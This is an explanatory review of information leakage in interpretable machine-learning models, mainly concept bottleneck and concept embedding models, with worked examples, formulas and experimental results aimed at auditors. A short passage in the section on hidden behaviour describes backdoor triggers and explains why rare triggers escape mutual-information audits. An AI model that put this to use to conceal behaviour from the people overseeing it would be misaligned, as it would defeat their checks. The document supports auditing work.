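# Information leakage in interpretable-by-design models: how to find it, measure it and judge what it hides

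## Interpretable-by-design models and the meaning of leakage

An interpretable-by-design model is a machine-learning model whose structure is meant to explain its output without a separate explanation tool. Its computation passes through parts that a person can inspect, such as a list of named concepts with scores, a curve for each input feature or a set of matching image patches. These parts form the model's readout. An ordinary deep neural network has no readout, and its intermediate values are thousands of unlabeled numbers, so anyone who wants to know why it graded an x-ray as severe has to reconstruct the reason from outside.

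If a model relies only on what its readout displays, we can check the model by checking the readout. A readable unit leaks when it carries information beyond what its label indicates and the rest of the model has access to that information. The model can then rely on information that its explanation leaves out, so checking the readout is no longer enough. This often happens without a loss of accuracy that would reveal the problem.

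### The case for models that explain themselves

The best-known argument for building such models comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, criticized the practice of training an opaque model and then fitting a second, simpler model to explain it. Her main objection is that the explanation has to be wrong somewhere, because a readable model that matched the original everywhere would make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

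A model can also match another model's outputs while using different features. Reporters at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. Their model depended on race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin points out that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. COMPAS may not depend on race beyond those correlations, and the fitted model can't show whether it does.

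Rudin calls it a myth that readable models predict less well, at least for data whose columns already mean something. Her main example is a list of three rules that predicts arrest within two years from age, sex and number of prior offenses. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. She also recalls a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, but being able to read the models let the team correct the data and improve the predictions significantly.

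Rudin expects accurate, readable models to exist because of the Rashomon set, the set of all models that fit a given dataset about equally well. Since data are finite, this set may be large and varied, in which case it probably contains a model that a person can read. The argument doesn't guarantee that such models are easy to find, and building them takes computing time and domain expertise. Rudin also thinks no single definition of interpretability will ever cover all fields. Still, for some high-stakes decisions, she suggests a possible mandate against using black boxes where an interpretable model performs as well.

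Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables, where a column headed "age" contains ages. A photograph has no columns, so a network has to construct its own units and somebody has to label them. Rudin holds that an interpretable model's explanation is faithful to what the model computes. She is right about the arithmetic, but the arithmetic can't show whether the unit labeled "wing bar" responds to wing bars.

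### Four architectures and what each asks an auditor to accept

**Concept bottleneck models.** Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea: make the network predict named concepts first, and let it predict the label from those alone. In symbols,

$$\hat y = f(g(x))$$

where the concept encoder $g$ turns an input $x$ into concept scores $\hat c = g(x)$ and the label predictor $f$ turns the scores into a label. They tried it on knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing color. Their best bottleneck models slightly beat a standard network on the knees (an error of 0.418 against 0.441 on a severity scale from 0 to 3) and came close on the birds (19.9% wrong against 17.5%). The auditor has to accept that the image influences the label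 only through the named concepts. Strictly, the formula guarantees only that it does so through the numbers in $\hat c$.

**Neural additive models.** Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, gave each input feature a small network of its own and added up the outputs:

$$y = b + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$$

For a yes-or-no outcome, a fixed function converts the sum into a probability. Each $f_i$ is a shape function, a curve you can plot. The builders shift every curve to average zero over the training data and put the baseline into $b$, so a positive value pushes the prediction up and a negative one pushes it down. Agarwal and colleagues call the plots an "exact description" of how the model computes a prediction, which is true as far as the computation goes. In a footnote, they add that additive models are interpretable only if their input features are.

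**Prototype networks.** The network of Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, classifies a bird by comparing parts of its picture with stored examples. Convolutional layers turn the image into a grid of vectors $z$, one per patch. The network also stores prototype vectors $p_j$, ten per species, each of which training ties to a patch of a real training image. The similarity score for prototype $j$ is

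$$s_j(x) = \max_{z}\ \log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

with $\epsilon$ a small constant, so a smaller distance gives a higher score. A linear layer then weighs the scores and adds them up for each species. In one example, a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype head of its own species and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. Chen and colleagues stress that the network really uses these comparisons to classify, and it does. But the distance is between internal vectors, while the user looks at two pictures. The auditor has to accept that closeness in the first sense is likeness in the second.

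**Kolmogorov-Arnold networks.** An ordinary network multiplies signals by learned weights and passes the sums through a fixed nonlinear function. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, inspired by a theorem of Kolmogorov and Arnold, put a learned function of one variable on every connection and left the nodes to do nothing but add:

$$x_{l+1,j} = \sum_i \phi_{l,j,i}(x_{l,i})$$

Here $x_{l,i}$ is the value of node $i$ in layer $l$, and each $\phi$ is a spline, a smooth curve pieced together from short polynomial segments. A person can plot every curve. Liu and colleagues concluded from small scientific problems, including one in knot theory, that such networks are easier to interpret than ordinary ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, lists them among the designs for built-in interpretability.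 The auditor has to accept that seeing all the curves amounts to understanding the function. With a single layer and a single output, this is as plausible as it is for an additive model, because the two formulas are the same. With more layers, the later curves plot functions of internal sums that have no names.

### How a concept bottleneck model learns and passes on its concepts

Most of the evidence on leakage concerns concept bottleneck models, and much of it turns on two design choices.

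A concept can reach the label predictor in several forms. A hard concept is 0 or 1, a soft concept is a probability between 0 and 1, and a logit concept is an unbounded score, which the sigmoid function $\sigma(\ell) = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$ would convert into a probability. Suppose two x-rays have bone-spur probabilities of 0.90 and 0.97. If the concepts are hard, both values become 1 and the label predictor cannot distinguish the x-rays. If they are logits, the values are about 2.2 and 3.5, so the difference is preserved.

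The other choice is how to train the two halves. Write $L_C$ for the penalty on wrong concepts and $L_Y$ for the penalty on wrong labels, with sums running over the training examples. Independent training fits each half to the true concepts $c$:

$$\hat g = \arg\min_g \sum L_C(g(x),c), \qquad \hat f = \arg\min_f \sum L_Y(f(c),y)$$

Sequential training fits $\hat g$ in the same way, freezes it, and trains the label predictor on its outputs, mistakes included:

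$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum L_Y(f(\hat g(x)),y)$$

Joint training fits both halves at once:

$$\hat f,\hat g = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum \big[L_Y(f(g(x)),y) + \lambda L_C(g(x),c)\big]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight training gives to the concepts relative to the label. When $\lambda$ is zero, the concept labels have no influence and the model is an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues chose 1 for the knee dataset and 0.01 for the bird dataset.

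Under joint training, errors in predicting the label change the concept encoder. Koh and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the model's version of each concept can adapt to improve the predictions. An auditor should also treat it as a warning, because a concept that has adapted to predict the label may no longer quite match its name.

Researchers use the terms "hard" and "soft" differently. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) reserve "hard CBM" for a model with binary concepts and independent training, and use "soft" and "logit" for jointly trained models. Other researchers use the terms to describe only the form of the concepts, not how the model was trained. Two models called "soft" may therefore have learned their concepts under quite different training schemes.

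Concept bottleneck models also permit interventions. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artifact for a bone spur can overwrite the score and see how the label changes. For a set $S$ of concepts to correct, the label predictor receives the true $c_i$ for every concept in $S$ and the predicted $\hat c_i$ for the others. On the knee x-rays, correcting two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For the birds, the concept scores are logits, which have no natural "true value", so Koh and colleagues moved each corrected score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its range in training. Overwriting a swelling score shows how the model's prediction depends on that score, but not how swelling affects a knee.

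Interventions can test a model as well as correct it. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) lists three things that researchers commonly check: whether the labels are accurate, whether the concepts are accurate, and whether the labels improve as true concepts replace predicted ones. A model can fail the last check even if it predicts well without intervention. Koh and colleagues trained a joint model for the knee task with $\lambda = 0.01$, and giving it true concepts made its predictions slightly worse.

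### Entropy and mutual information

Definitions of leakage borrow two quantities from information theory. The entropy of a variable measures uncertainty about it in bits:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another:

$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A\mid B)$$

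Suppose half of all knees in a clinic have severe arthritis, half have bone spurs, and the two are both present or both absent in 75% of cases. The uncertainty about the label $Y$, whether the arthritis is severe, is $H(Y) = 1$ bit. Knowing the true concept $C$, whether the knee has bone spurs, reduces it to $-0.75\log_2 0.75 - 0.25\log_2 0.25 \approx 0.81$ bits. The true concept therefore provides $I(C;Y) \approx 0.19$ bits of information about the label.

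Suppose a model scores bone spurs at 0.9 for a severe knee with spurs, 0.8 for a mild knee with spurs, 0.2 for a severe knee without them and 0.1 for a mild knee without them. Every score is correct when rounded to 0 or 1, so concept accuracy is 100%. But anyone who knows what the four scores mean can also tell whether the knee is severe or mild. The score therefore carries the full 1 bit of information about the label, 0.81 bits more than the presence of bone spurs does. No real model is this neat, but the example shows that high concept accuracy does not rule out leakage.

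### Defining leakage

In plain words, a concept leaks when it carries information that helps predict the label but does not fit the concept's meaning. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) defines it in roughly this way and adds that accurate concepts can leak too. The formal versions compare the model's unit $\hat C_i$ with the true concept $C_i$. Espinosa Zarlenga, following Parisini and colleagues, distinguishes two forms. Task leakage is extra information about the label:

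$$I(\hat C_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y)$$

Interconcept leakage is extra information about some other concept $C_j$:

$$I(\hat C_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j)$$

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, take all the concepts together and ask how much the predicted ones add for someone who already knows the true ones:

$$I(Y;\hat C\mid C) = H(Y\mid C) - H(Y\mid \hat C, C)$$

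In the knee example both approaches give 0.81 bits. They need not agree. For a single concept, a little algebra gives

$$I(\hat C;Y) - I(C;Y) = I(Y;\hat C\mid C) - I(Y;C\mid \hat C)$$

A comparison of totals detects the left side. The right side is the information that leaked in minus the information about the true concept that the unit lost. Suppose a bone-spur unit records some other sign instead of spurs, and that sign predicts severity equally well. The totals match, so the comparison gives zero even though the unit's meaning has changed entirely. The conditional version would detect the change, provided the other sign adds information about severity beyond what spurs give.

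With several concepts the opposite can happen. If the bone-spur score also encodes joint space narrowing, it will predict severity better than true spurs do, and the comparison for that one concept will show task leakage. But because narrowing is already on the concept list, someone who knows all the true concepts learns nothing new from the score, and the measure of Makonnen and colleagues stays at zero. An auditor who reads "no leakage" should therefore ask which definition was used.

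Leakage can improve a model's predictions when the named concepts omit something relevant to the label. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts record, so training rewards the model for encoding any hint of spread in the tumor-grade score. Espinosa Zarlenga counts a concept set as complete when $I(Y;X\mid C)$ is near zero, meaning that the input adds almost no information about the label once the concepts are known. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) calls a set incomplete when it cannot fully explain the label, which implies $H(Y\mid C) > 0$. This test is stricter because it also counts uncertainty that the input cannot resolve.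 If two radiologists would grade the same x-ray differently, for example, some uncertainty about the grade remains whatever concepts are listed, and leakage cannot remove it. The useful quantity for an audit is therefore $I(Y;X\mid C)$, since it measures only the information that the input could add.

Some designers deal with an incomplete list of concepts by adding a side channel, a path that carries information from the input to the label predictor outside the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga classes this as leakage too. It helps auditors to distinguish side channels from leaking concepts, because only side channels are visible in the architecture diagram.

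### Information present, information used, behavior hidden

Discussions of leakage often run together three facts about a model, and each can hold without the others.

A unit may contain extra information without the rest of the model using it. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, describe how the information enters a score and how the model comes to use it. A soft score reflects how far an input lies from the boundary between having the concept and lacking it, so it encodes something about the input's position among all inputs. The label predictor, trained on such scores, learns to use this information. In the knee example, a label predictor that rounded every score before using it would discard the hidden 0.81 bits. Barez and colleagues urge the same caution about what the presence of information shows in ordinary networks,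 where researchers spent years cataloguing facts they could recover from internal values.

Hidden behavior is a systematic response of the model that its readout does not reveal. Leakage can cause it when the label predictor uses the leaked information. For example, the readout may show "bone spur: likely" for two patients while the model grades one knee as severe and the other as mild. But a model can also hide behavior with hardly any leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared several concept models on scores for task and interconcept leakage. A standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.0523 for task leakage and 0.0124 for interconcept leakage, while a variant named ECBM scored 0.0017 and 0.0000. ECBM's scores are so low because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. The comparison used a single training run, but the point does not depend on the exact numbers.

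Even a leak that the model uses may hide little. If the bone-spur score duplicates the joint-space score and both are shown, a reader who looks at the whole list misses little about the label, though correcting only one of the scores may have odd effects.

Most hidden behavior is presumably an accidental by-product of training that rewards accuracy, but some may be deliberate. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a rare trigger in the training data so that the finished model gives a chosen output whenever the trigger appears. Parisini and colleagues cite recent work in which leakage made such attacks easier. A planted response can use the same spare capacity in a concept score as an accidental one, but it is far harder to find with mutual information, which is an average over inputs. A trigger that appears in one input out of 10,000 has an entropy of about 0.0015 bits, so a unit that records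 the trigger perfectly adds at most that much to any total, and nothing if the audit data contain no triggers.

### The auditor's three questions

Readable units differ in how much information they can carry. A hard concept carries at most 1 bit. A soft score or a logit is a real number, so in practice it has no such limit, and some newer models attach a whole vector to each concept but still display only one score. Additive models are more transparent in this respect, because each curve depends on one feature and the plot shows everything the curve does with that feature.

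To find out what the model uses, the auditor has to change a unit, or remove part of the information it carries, and see whether the output changes. Measuring the unit in isolation cannot show this. She also has to look for paths that bypass the readout, as ECBM shows.

When a model learns its own concepts from pixels, a concept's label may not match what the model has learned. Rudin cites a neural network for reading x-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" printed in the image, which indicated the type of machine. She writes that the problem would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model. That is too optimistic for a model that learns its own concepts, because a unit labeled "fluid in the lungs" could also respond to the printed word, and the radiologist would see a confident score for fluid in the lungs.

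## How concept scores carry more than their concepts

An auditor who suspects leakage first has to find out which concept scores carry the extra information and what in the data or training put it there. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that has to tell cats from dogs using only two concepts, "fur" and "tail". Nearly all cats and dogs have both, so the true concepts can't separate them. But the concept encoder receives the whole image, so it can learn to score fur slightly above tail for cats and tail slightly above fur for dogs. A label predictor can then identify the animal by comparing the two scores.

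Suppose a model gives cats 0.95 for fur and 0.93 for tail, and gives dogs the reverse. A person reading the scores sees two confident and correct concepts in both cases, but the order of the scores reveals the label. Joint training rewards this arrangement because it reduces the label loss far more than it increases the concept loss. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so lowering one correct score from 0.95 to 0.93 adds ln(0.95/0.93), or about 0.02. If cats and dogs are equally common, a label predictor with no other information has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on every picture. Using the order of the two scores reduces that loss to almost zero. With the concept weight λ at 0.01, the value that Koh and colleagues chose for their birds, distorting the score adds only about 0.0002 to the total loss.

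The label predictor must be very sensitive to exploit such a small gap. A linear predictor must multiply a difference of 0.02 by about 230 to turn it into 99% confidence. If the model passes logits to the predictor, the same two scores are about 0.36 apart and a factor of 13 is enough, so logits make this kind of leakage easier to use.

With these numbers, a correct intervention can also cause a wrong prediction. A supervisor looks at a dog, confirms that it has fur and sets the fur score to 1. Fur now scores higher than tail, so the model classifies the dog as a cat. The correction was accurate, but it erased the difference in scores that the label predictor relied on.

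The standard training objective allows concept scores to carry extra information, because the concept loss penalizes a unit for failing to predict its concept but not for predicting other things. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, conclude that these models don't impose a true bottleneck. Training increases $I(\hat C_i;C_i)$, the mutual information between a unit and its concept, but doesn't constrain $I(\hat C_i;X\mid C_i)$, the information the unit encodes about the input beyond its concept, so in the worst case a unit can encode the entire input.

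### A probability reveals a distance

In the fur and tail example, the encoder adapts to the label. Mahinpei and colleagues tested whether training the encoder first, without the labels, prevents leakage. They chose a task that would make any leakage obvious.

Mahinpei and colleagues took images of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset and removed every 4 and every 5, keeping equal numbers of odd and even digits. The model had two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and its task was to say whether a digit was odd or even. Both concepts were false for every image, so their true values carried zero bits about the label and could not be used to beat 50% accuracy. The researchers trained the encoder first, froze it and then trained a label predictor on the encoder's two concept probabilities. The predictor reached 69% accuracy. By a standard inequality, the two probabilities must have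 carried at least 0.11 bits about whether the digit was odd or even.

The information got through because a soft score reflects an input's distance from the concept's boundary. For a linear encoder, this is exact. If the logit is

$$\ell_i(x) = w_i\cdot x + b_i$$

then the distance from $x$ to the boundary is $|\ell_i(x)|/\lVert w_i\rVert$, and the sigmoid function only rescales the logit without merging different values. Two digits that are both clearly not a 4 still get different scores if one lies farther from the boundary. Each concept therefore gives the label predictor one coordinate of the image. With as many independent concepts as the image has dimensions, the label predictor could recover the whole image. The boundaries of a deep network are curved, but the same thing happens less neatly.

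In the digit experiment, the scores largely followed the first principal component, the direction in which the images vary most. This component had a correlation of -0.72 with the "is a 4" score and -0.67 with the "is a 5" score. A classifier given only this component could tell odd from even 86% of the time. The two concept scores gave the label predictor an approximate version of the component, which was useful for telling odd from even but had nothing to do with fours or fives.

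A second experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues shows that an encoder may change its input very little. They generated points with two features and three mutually exclusive concepts, and drew a label boundary that cut across the concepts. The true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy, and the encoder picked the right concept 87.0% of the time. Together, the encoder and label predictor reached 95.9% accuracy, well above the 74.5% expected if the scores carried only the concepts, and close to the 99.3% of a network that used the features directly. Plots of the concept scores showed the original cloud of points, mildly distorted. Passing the scores through a sigmoid distorted the cloud more and reduced accuracy to 89.5%, so the amount of leakage depended on a design choice unrelated to the concepts' meaning.

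Mahinpei and colleagues warn against reading the small drop from 99.3% to 95.9% as evidence that the concepts explain the label well. In their medical example, a model's score for "increased tremors" may predict Parkinson's disease very well even if tremors themselves are only weakly related to the disease in the data. A researcher would then be wrong to conclude from the score's predictive power that tremors are strongly related to Parkinson's.

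Comparing how well soft and hard concepts predict the label can help identify problems with the concept list. If soft scores predict it much better, the listed concepts may be irrelevant to the task, or an expert may need to split some of them into finer ones.

### Concepts with no meaning

If scores leak because they record position, a concept needn't mean anything to leak. Mahinpei and colleagues checked this with the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. They drew random flat boundaries through the space of images and defined a "concept" as falling on one side of a boundary. They then trained models to tell odd from even digits using only these concepts. Averaged over ten runs, the accuracies were:

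| Number of random concepts | Hard concepts | Soft concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network given all 784 pixels scored 99%. Soft scores for 100 meaningless concepts were enough to make up most of the difference between guessing and 99%.

The hard column matters at least as much for an audit. A yes-or-no answer about a random boundary records which side of it an image is on, and many such answers together give the image's approximate position. The formal definitions of leakage compare a unit with its true concept, so this needn't count as leakage, because the true values of the random concepts are themselves informative. The definitions assume that the concept has a meaning and that the annotations capture it, so a model can pass a leakage test and still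 classify with meaningless concepts.

Hardening the scores does remove leakage in some simpler cases. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes artificial clusters of points whose concept labels contain no information about the target. A model with soft concepts classified the points with high accuracy, but switching to hard concepts lowered its accuracy to about 50%, the level expected from uninformative concepts.

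### A missing concept comes through the others

In the experiments so far, the concepts were irrelevant or random. More often, a concept list is relevant but incomplete, and Mahinpei and colleagues built a case in which they knew exactly what was missing. They drew three independent numbers, x, y and z, from a normal distribution centered on zero, and turned them into seven input features. Each concept recorded whether a given number was positive, and the label was "yes" if at least two of the three numbers were positive.

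One jointly trained model had concepts for x, y and z. Another had concepts only for x and y, so it should have performed worse by a calculable amount.

The measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case, with ties counting half. If x and y are both positive, which happens a quarter of the time, the label is always "yes". If neither is positive, also a quarter of the time, it is always "no". In the remaining half of cases exactly one is positive, and the label depends entirely on z. Half of all "yes" cases and half of all "no" cases therefore come from this mixed group. A predictor that knows only the two true concepts ranks every pair correctly except when both cases are mixed, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Those pairs are ties, so

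$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 0.875$$

A network trained on the true values of the two concepts achieved exactly this, while the two-concept bottleneck model achieved 0.999. The true values of x and y provide half a bit of information about the label and z determines the other half, so nearly all of that other half must have come through the scores labeled x and y.

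The same reasoning gives a maximum accuracy of 75% for true concepts, because the label is certain in the unmixed half of cases and guessing gets half of the mixed cases right. Mahinpei and colleagues mistakenly put the ceiling at about 83% because they treat the label as two thirds known and one third guessed, but z decides the outcome in half of all cases. Their network's measured accuracy was 75%. The bottleneck model's accuracy of over 90% is therefore further above the ceiling than their figure implies.

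Predicting each concept from each unit alone showed where z had gone. In the two-concept model, the x and y units each predicted z with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 would be chance. This slightly lowered their AUCs for their own concepts, to 0.97 and 0.98, compared with 0.9995 or more in the three-concept model. An auditor who checked only how well the units predicted their own concepts would have seen nothing alarming. Even the three-concept model was impure, since each of its units predicted the other two concepts with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.67, although the three concepts were independent and the list was complete.

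An obvious remedy is to add a spare unit that can hold the missing information, and Mahinpei and colleagues added one, with no assigned concept, to the two-concept model. This reduced the leakage but did not end it. The x and y units still predicted z with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69, about the same as in the three-concept model. The spare unit predicted z with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4, and they conclude that it did not reliably learn the missing concept. That conclusion may be too strong. A unit without a label can encode z with its sign reversed, so an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1. An average of 0.4 with such a wide spread would be expected if the unit encoded z well in many runs but with varying sign.

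Another remedy is to force the units to be uncorrelated. Concept whitening does this during training, while aligning chosen directions inside the network with concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues trained such a model to classify digits from 1 to 6 as below 4 or not, with units aligned to "is a 1" and "is a 2" and other units not aligned with any concept. The units passed the technique's own purity tests, but each of the concepts "is a 1", "is a 2" and "is a 3" could still be recovered from any single unit.

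There were two reasons for this. First, the purity tests reduce each unit to a single summary number, while the rest of the network uses the unit's full, many-valued output. Second, being uncorrelated is a much weaker property than being independent. For example, if U is equally likely to be -1, 0 or 1, then U and its square have zero correlation, even though U determines its square exactly.

Leakage also distorted the apparent importance of the concepts. The label rule treats x, y and z alike, but the trained label predictors gave x too much weight. These weights help make the model interpretable, so a reader relying on them would have overestimated the importance of x.

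### How much room hard concepts leave

A rough calculation shows why rounding the scores cannot guarantee a clean bottleneck. To name one of 200 bird species, a message needs

$$\log_2 200 \approx 7.6\ \text{bits}$$

The standard bird task has 112 concepts. As yes-or-no values, they can carry up to 112 bits, more than fourteen times as much as needed to identify one of the task's 200 species. Eight concepts would be enough, since eight binary values have 256 combinations. If an encoder used eight concepts to encode the species instead, about half of those values would still be correct by chance. With the other 104 concepts perfect, concept accuracy would be about 96%, no worse than that of real models.

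Soft scores can carry far more information. If a label predictor can reliably distinguish 100 levels of a score, one concept carries up to 6.6 bits, and two could be enough to identify the species. Hardening the concepts greatly reduces this capacity, but a long list of hard concepts can still carry a lot. Whether the concepts use this capacity depends on the training, and training an encoder independently of the label doesn't reward it for inventing a species code.

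Measurements on bird photographs suggest that concept scores do carry information about the species beyond the concepts themselves. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) used the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB). They trained several kinds of classifier to name the species from the true concepts that annotators had recorded for each photograph, and the best was correct 37.5% of the time. They then took the concept scores of a jointly trained concept bottleneck model, rounded them to 0 or 1 and fitted a simple linear classifier, which was correct 52% of the time.

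Some of the gap may not come from leakage. Each photograph has annotations from only one crowd worker, and many are wrong, but a model trained on thousands of them can average out the mistakes. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37% as the middle of a plausible range, not a ceiling. A gap of 15 points is still large enough to need an explanation.

Most research on CUB replaces the per-image annotations with a majority vote for each species, so every photograph of a species has the same concept values. Each species then has a unique pattern of 112 hard values that identifies it. An encoder that recognizes the species by any means can output the matching pattern and reach perfect concept accuracy. A leakage measure that compares predictions with these labels can't find extra information about the species, because the labels already contain all of it. Readers of a leakage result for CUB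 therefore need to know which set of labels it used.

### Four causes

Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to four causes: an incomplete list of concepts, overly expressive representations, a label predictor of the wrong form, and weak concept supervision. These causes often occur together but need different fixes.

**Incomplete concepts** encourage leakage during training. The clearest example is the model with no unit for z, where no concept could legitimately carry half a bit of information. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real datasets usually have incomplete concepts, because annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a future task will need.

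**Over-expressive representations** provide the means. Besides soft scores and vectors, features shared between concepts can open a route. In a typical model, the score for a concept is the product of a weight vector and one feature vector $g(x)$ that all the concepts share:

$$s_i(x) = w_i\cdot g(x) = \lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert g(x)\rVert\cos\theta_i$$

The angle $\theta_i$ measures how well the features match the concept, but the length of the feature vector, $\lVert g(x)\rVert$, multiplies every score. Saralajew and colleagues found that longer feature vectors tended to have more concepts with extreme scores (correlation 0.575). When they removed the effect of length, the model's accuracy at identifying species collapsed, so the length had been carrying information about the species that belonged to no single concept.

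**A misspecified label predictor** can cause leakage even when the concept list is complete. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts, A and B, is present. A linear label predictor can't represent this rule with hard concepts: whatever weights it uses, it gets at least one of the four combinations wrong. Under joint training, the encoder can make up for it by bending the scores:

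| Concepts present | Score for A | Score for B | Sum | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| A only | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | yes |
| B only | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | yes |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | no |

Every score rounds to the correct value, and the linear rule "yes if the sum is above 1.3" is now always right. But the score for A takes a different value in each row, so it alone reveals both B and the label. A more flexible label predictor would help by removing the need to encode extra information in the scores, but adding more concepts to the list would not.

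**Weak concept supervision** reduces the penalty for distorting concept scores, as the cat and dog arithmetic showed. In the experiment with the missing z, the two-concept model stayed above 90% accuracy whenever λ was 0.1 or less. With larger values, accuracy fell well below that of a standard network, as it should when a needed concept is missing. Saralajew and colleagues saw the effect of label pressure when they added joint training to a bird photograph model that had learned only from concepts. The share of species that a linear classifier could identify from the concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

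Most encoders predict each concept separately, which Havasi and colleagues identify as another reason for leakage. A hard model therefore cannot express that fur and scales never occur together. A soft model's label predictor can learn what a seemingly impossible combination of probabilities usually means, and so benefit from information that the individual concepts do not contain.

Some researchers also consider leakage a safety risk. Espinosa Zarlenga summarizes their argument that leakage can make interventions much less effective on data unlike the training data and can help a label predictor exploit accidental correlations.

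### Concept embedding models

Some newer designs deliberately widen the channel. *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) starts from the complaint that users have to choose between accuracy and interpretability, and replaces the single score for each concept with a vector. For every concept $i$, the network computes two vectors from the image, $\hat c_i^{+}$ for the concept being present and $\hat c_i^{-}$ for its being absent, together with a probability $\hat p_i$. It passes on a mixture of the two:

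$$\hat c_i = \hat p_i\,\hat c_i^{+} + (1-\hat p_i)\,\hat c_i^{-}$$

The user sees $\hat p_i$. The label predictor receives $\hat c_i$.

This is why Parisini and colleagues hold that such models leak by construction. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 to spotted wings for two birds, so that $\hat p_i = 1$ for both. The displayed scores are identical, but each bird has its own vector $\hat c_i^{+}$, and these vectors can differ in any way that helps to identify the species. With 112 concepts and a 16-number vector for each, the label predictor receives 1,792 numbers, while the user sees 112. Rounding the displayed probabilities would not change this, because the extra information is not in them.

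Saralajew and colleagues measured the difference on CUB with per-image annotations. Their concept embedding model identified the species correctly 67.5% of the time. A linear classifier reached 52.2% when it was given only the model's displayed scores and 68.6% when it was given the internal vectors. The result with the vectors shows that a linear classifier was adequate for the task, so the displayed scores lacked information that the vectors held. For an ordinary concept bottleneck model, the gap between the model's own accuracy and what its displayed scores supported was only about one point. *Measuring What Matters* also found more task leakage in the embedding model, which scored 0.098 in a single-run comparison, nearly twice the ordinary model's score.

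Correcting a concept in a concept embedding model leaves much of the leaked information in place, whereas in the cat and dog model it removed that information. When a user confirms that a concept is present, the concept embedding model sets $\hat p_i$ to 1 and passes on $\hat c_i^{+}$, which it still computes from the image. The remaining information helps accuracy, but it makes intervention tests a poor way to detect leakage, because the model may respond well to every correction and still rely heavily on information that no one can see.

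### Where bird classifiers put the extra information

One researcher's informal experiments on CUB suggest that the way models encode extra information in their concept scores can be surprisingly regular. If every model encoded it differently, an auditor would have to decode each one from scratch.

The researcher used 109 concepts with per-image annotations, so that a model could not simply look up a species' pattern. Each model started from an image network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and learned new layers for the concepts and the species. The approximate accuracies on new photographs, before and after replacing every predicted concept with an annotated value, were:

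| Training | Predicted concepts | Annotated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 70% | 15% |
| Sequential | 40% | 30% |
| Independent | near 0% | 40–50% |

Joint training beat sequential training by 30 points when the model used its own concept scores, but lost 55 points when the model was given annotated concepts instead. Its label predictor had learned to use the scores in a way that didn't match the annotators' meaning. Sequential training had a milder version of the same problem. The independent label predictor did best with annotated concepts because it had been trained on them, but it was useless with the encoder's predictions. The researcher attributed this to severe overfitting.

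The researcher then trained two joint models whose new layers started from different random values, and fed the concept scores of one into the label predictor of the other. Throughout training, these swapped pairs predicted labels nearly as accurately as the original pairs. The two models had learned to add similar extra information to their scores in similar ways. Changing the random disruption used in training (dropout) weakened the match somewhat, but accuracy remained far above that of a sequential model. Changing the weight on the concept loss weakened it more, and the further apart the two weights were, the less accurately each label predictor worked with the other model's scores.

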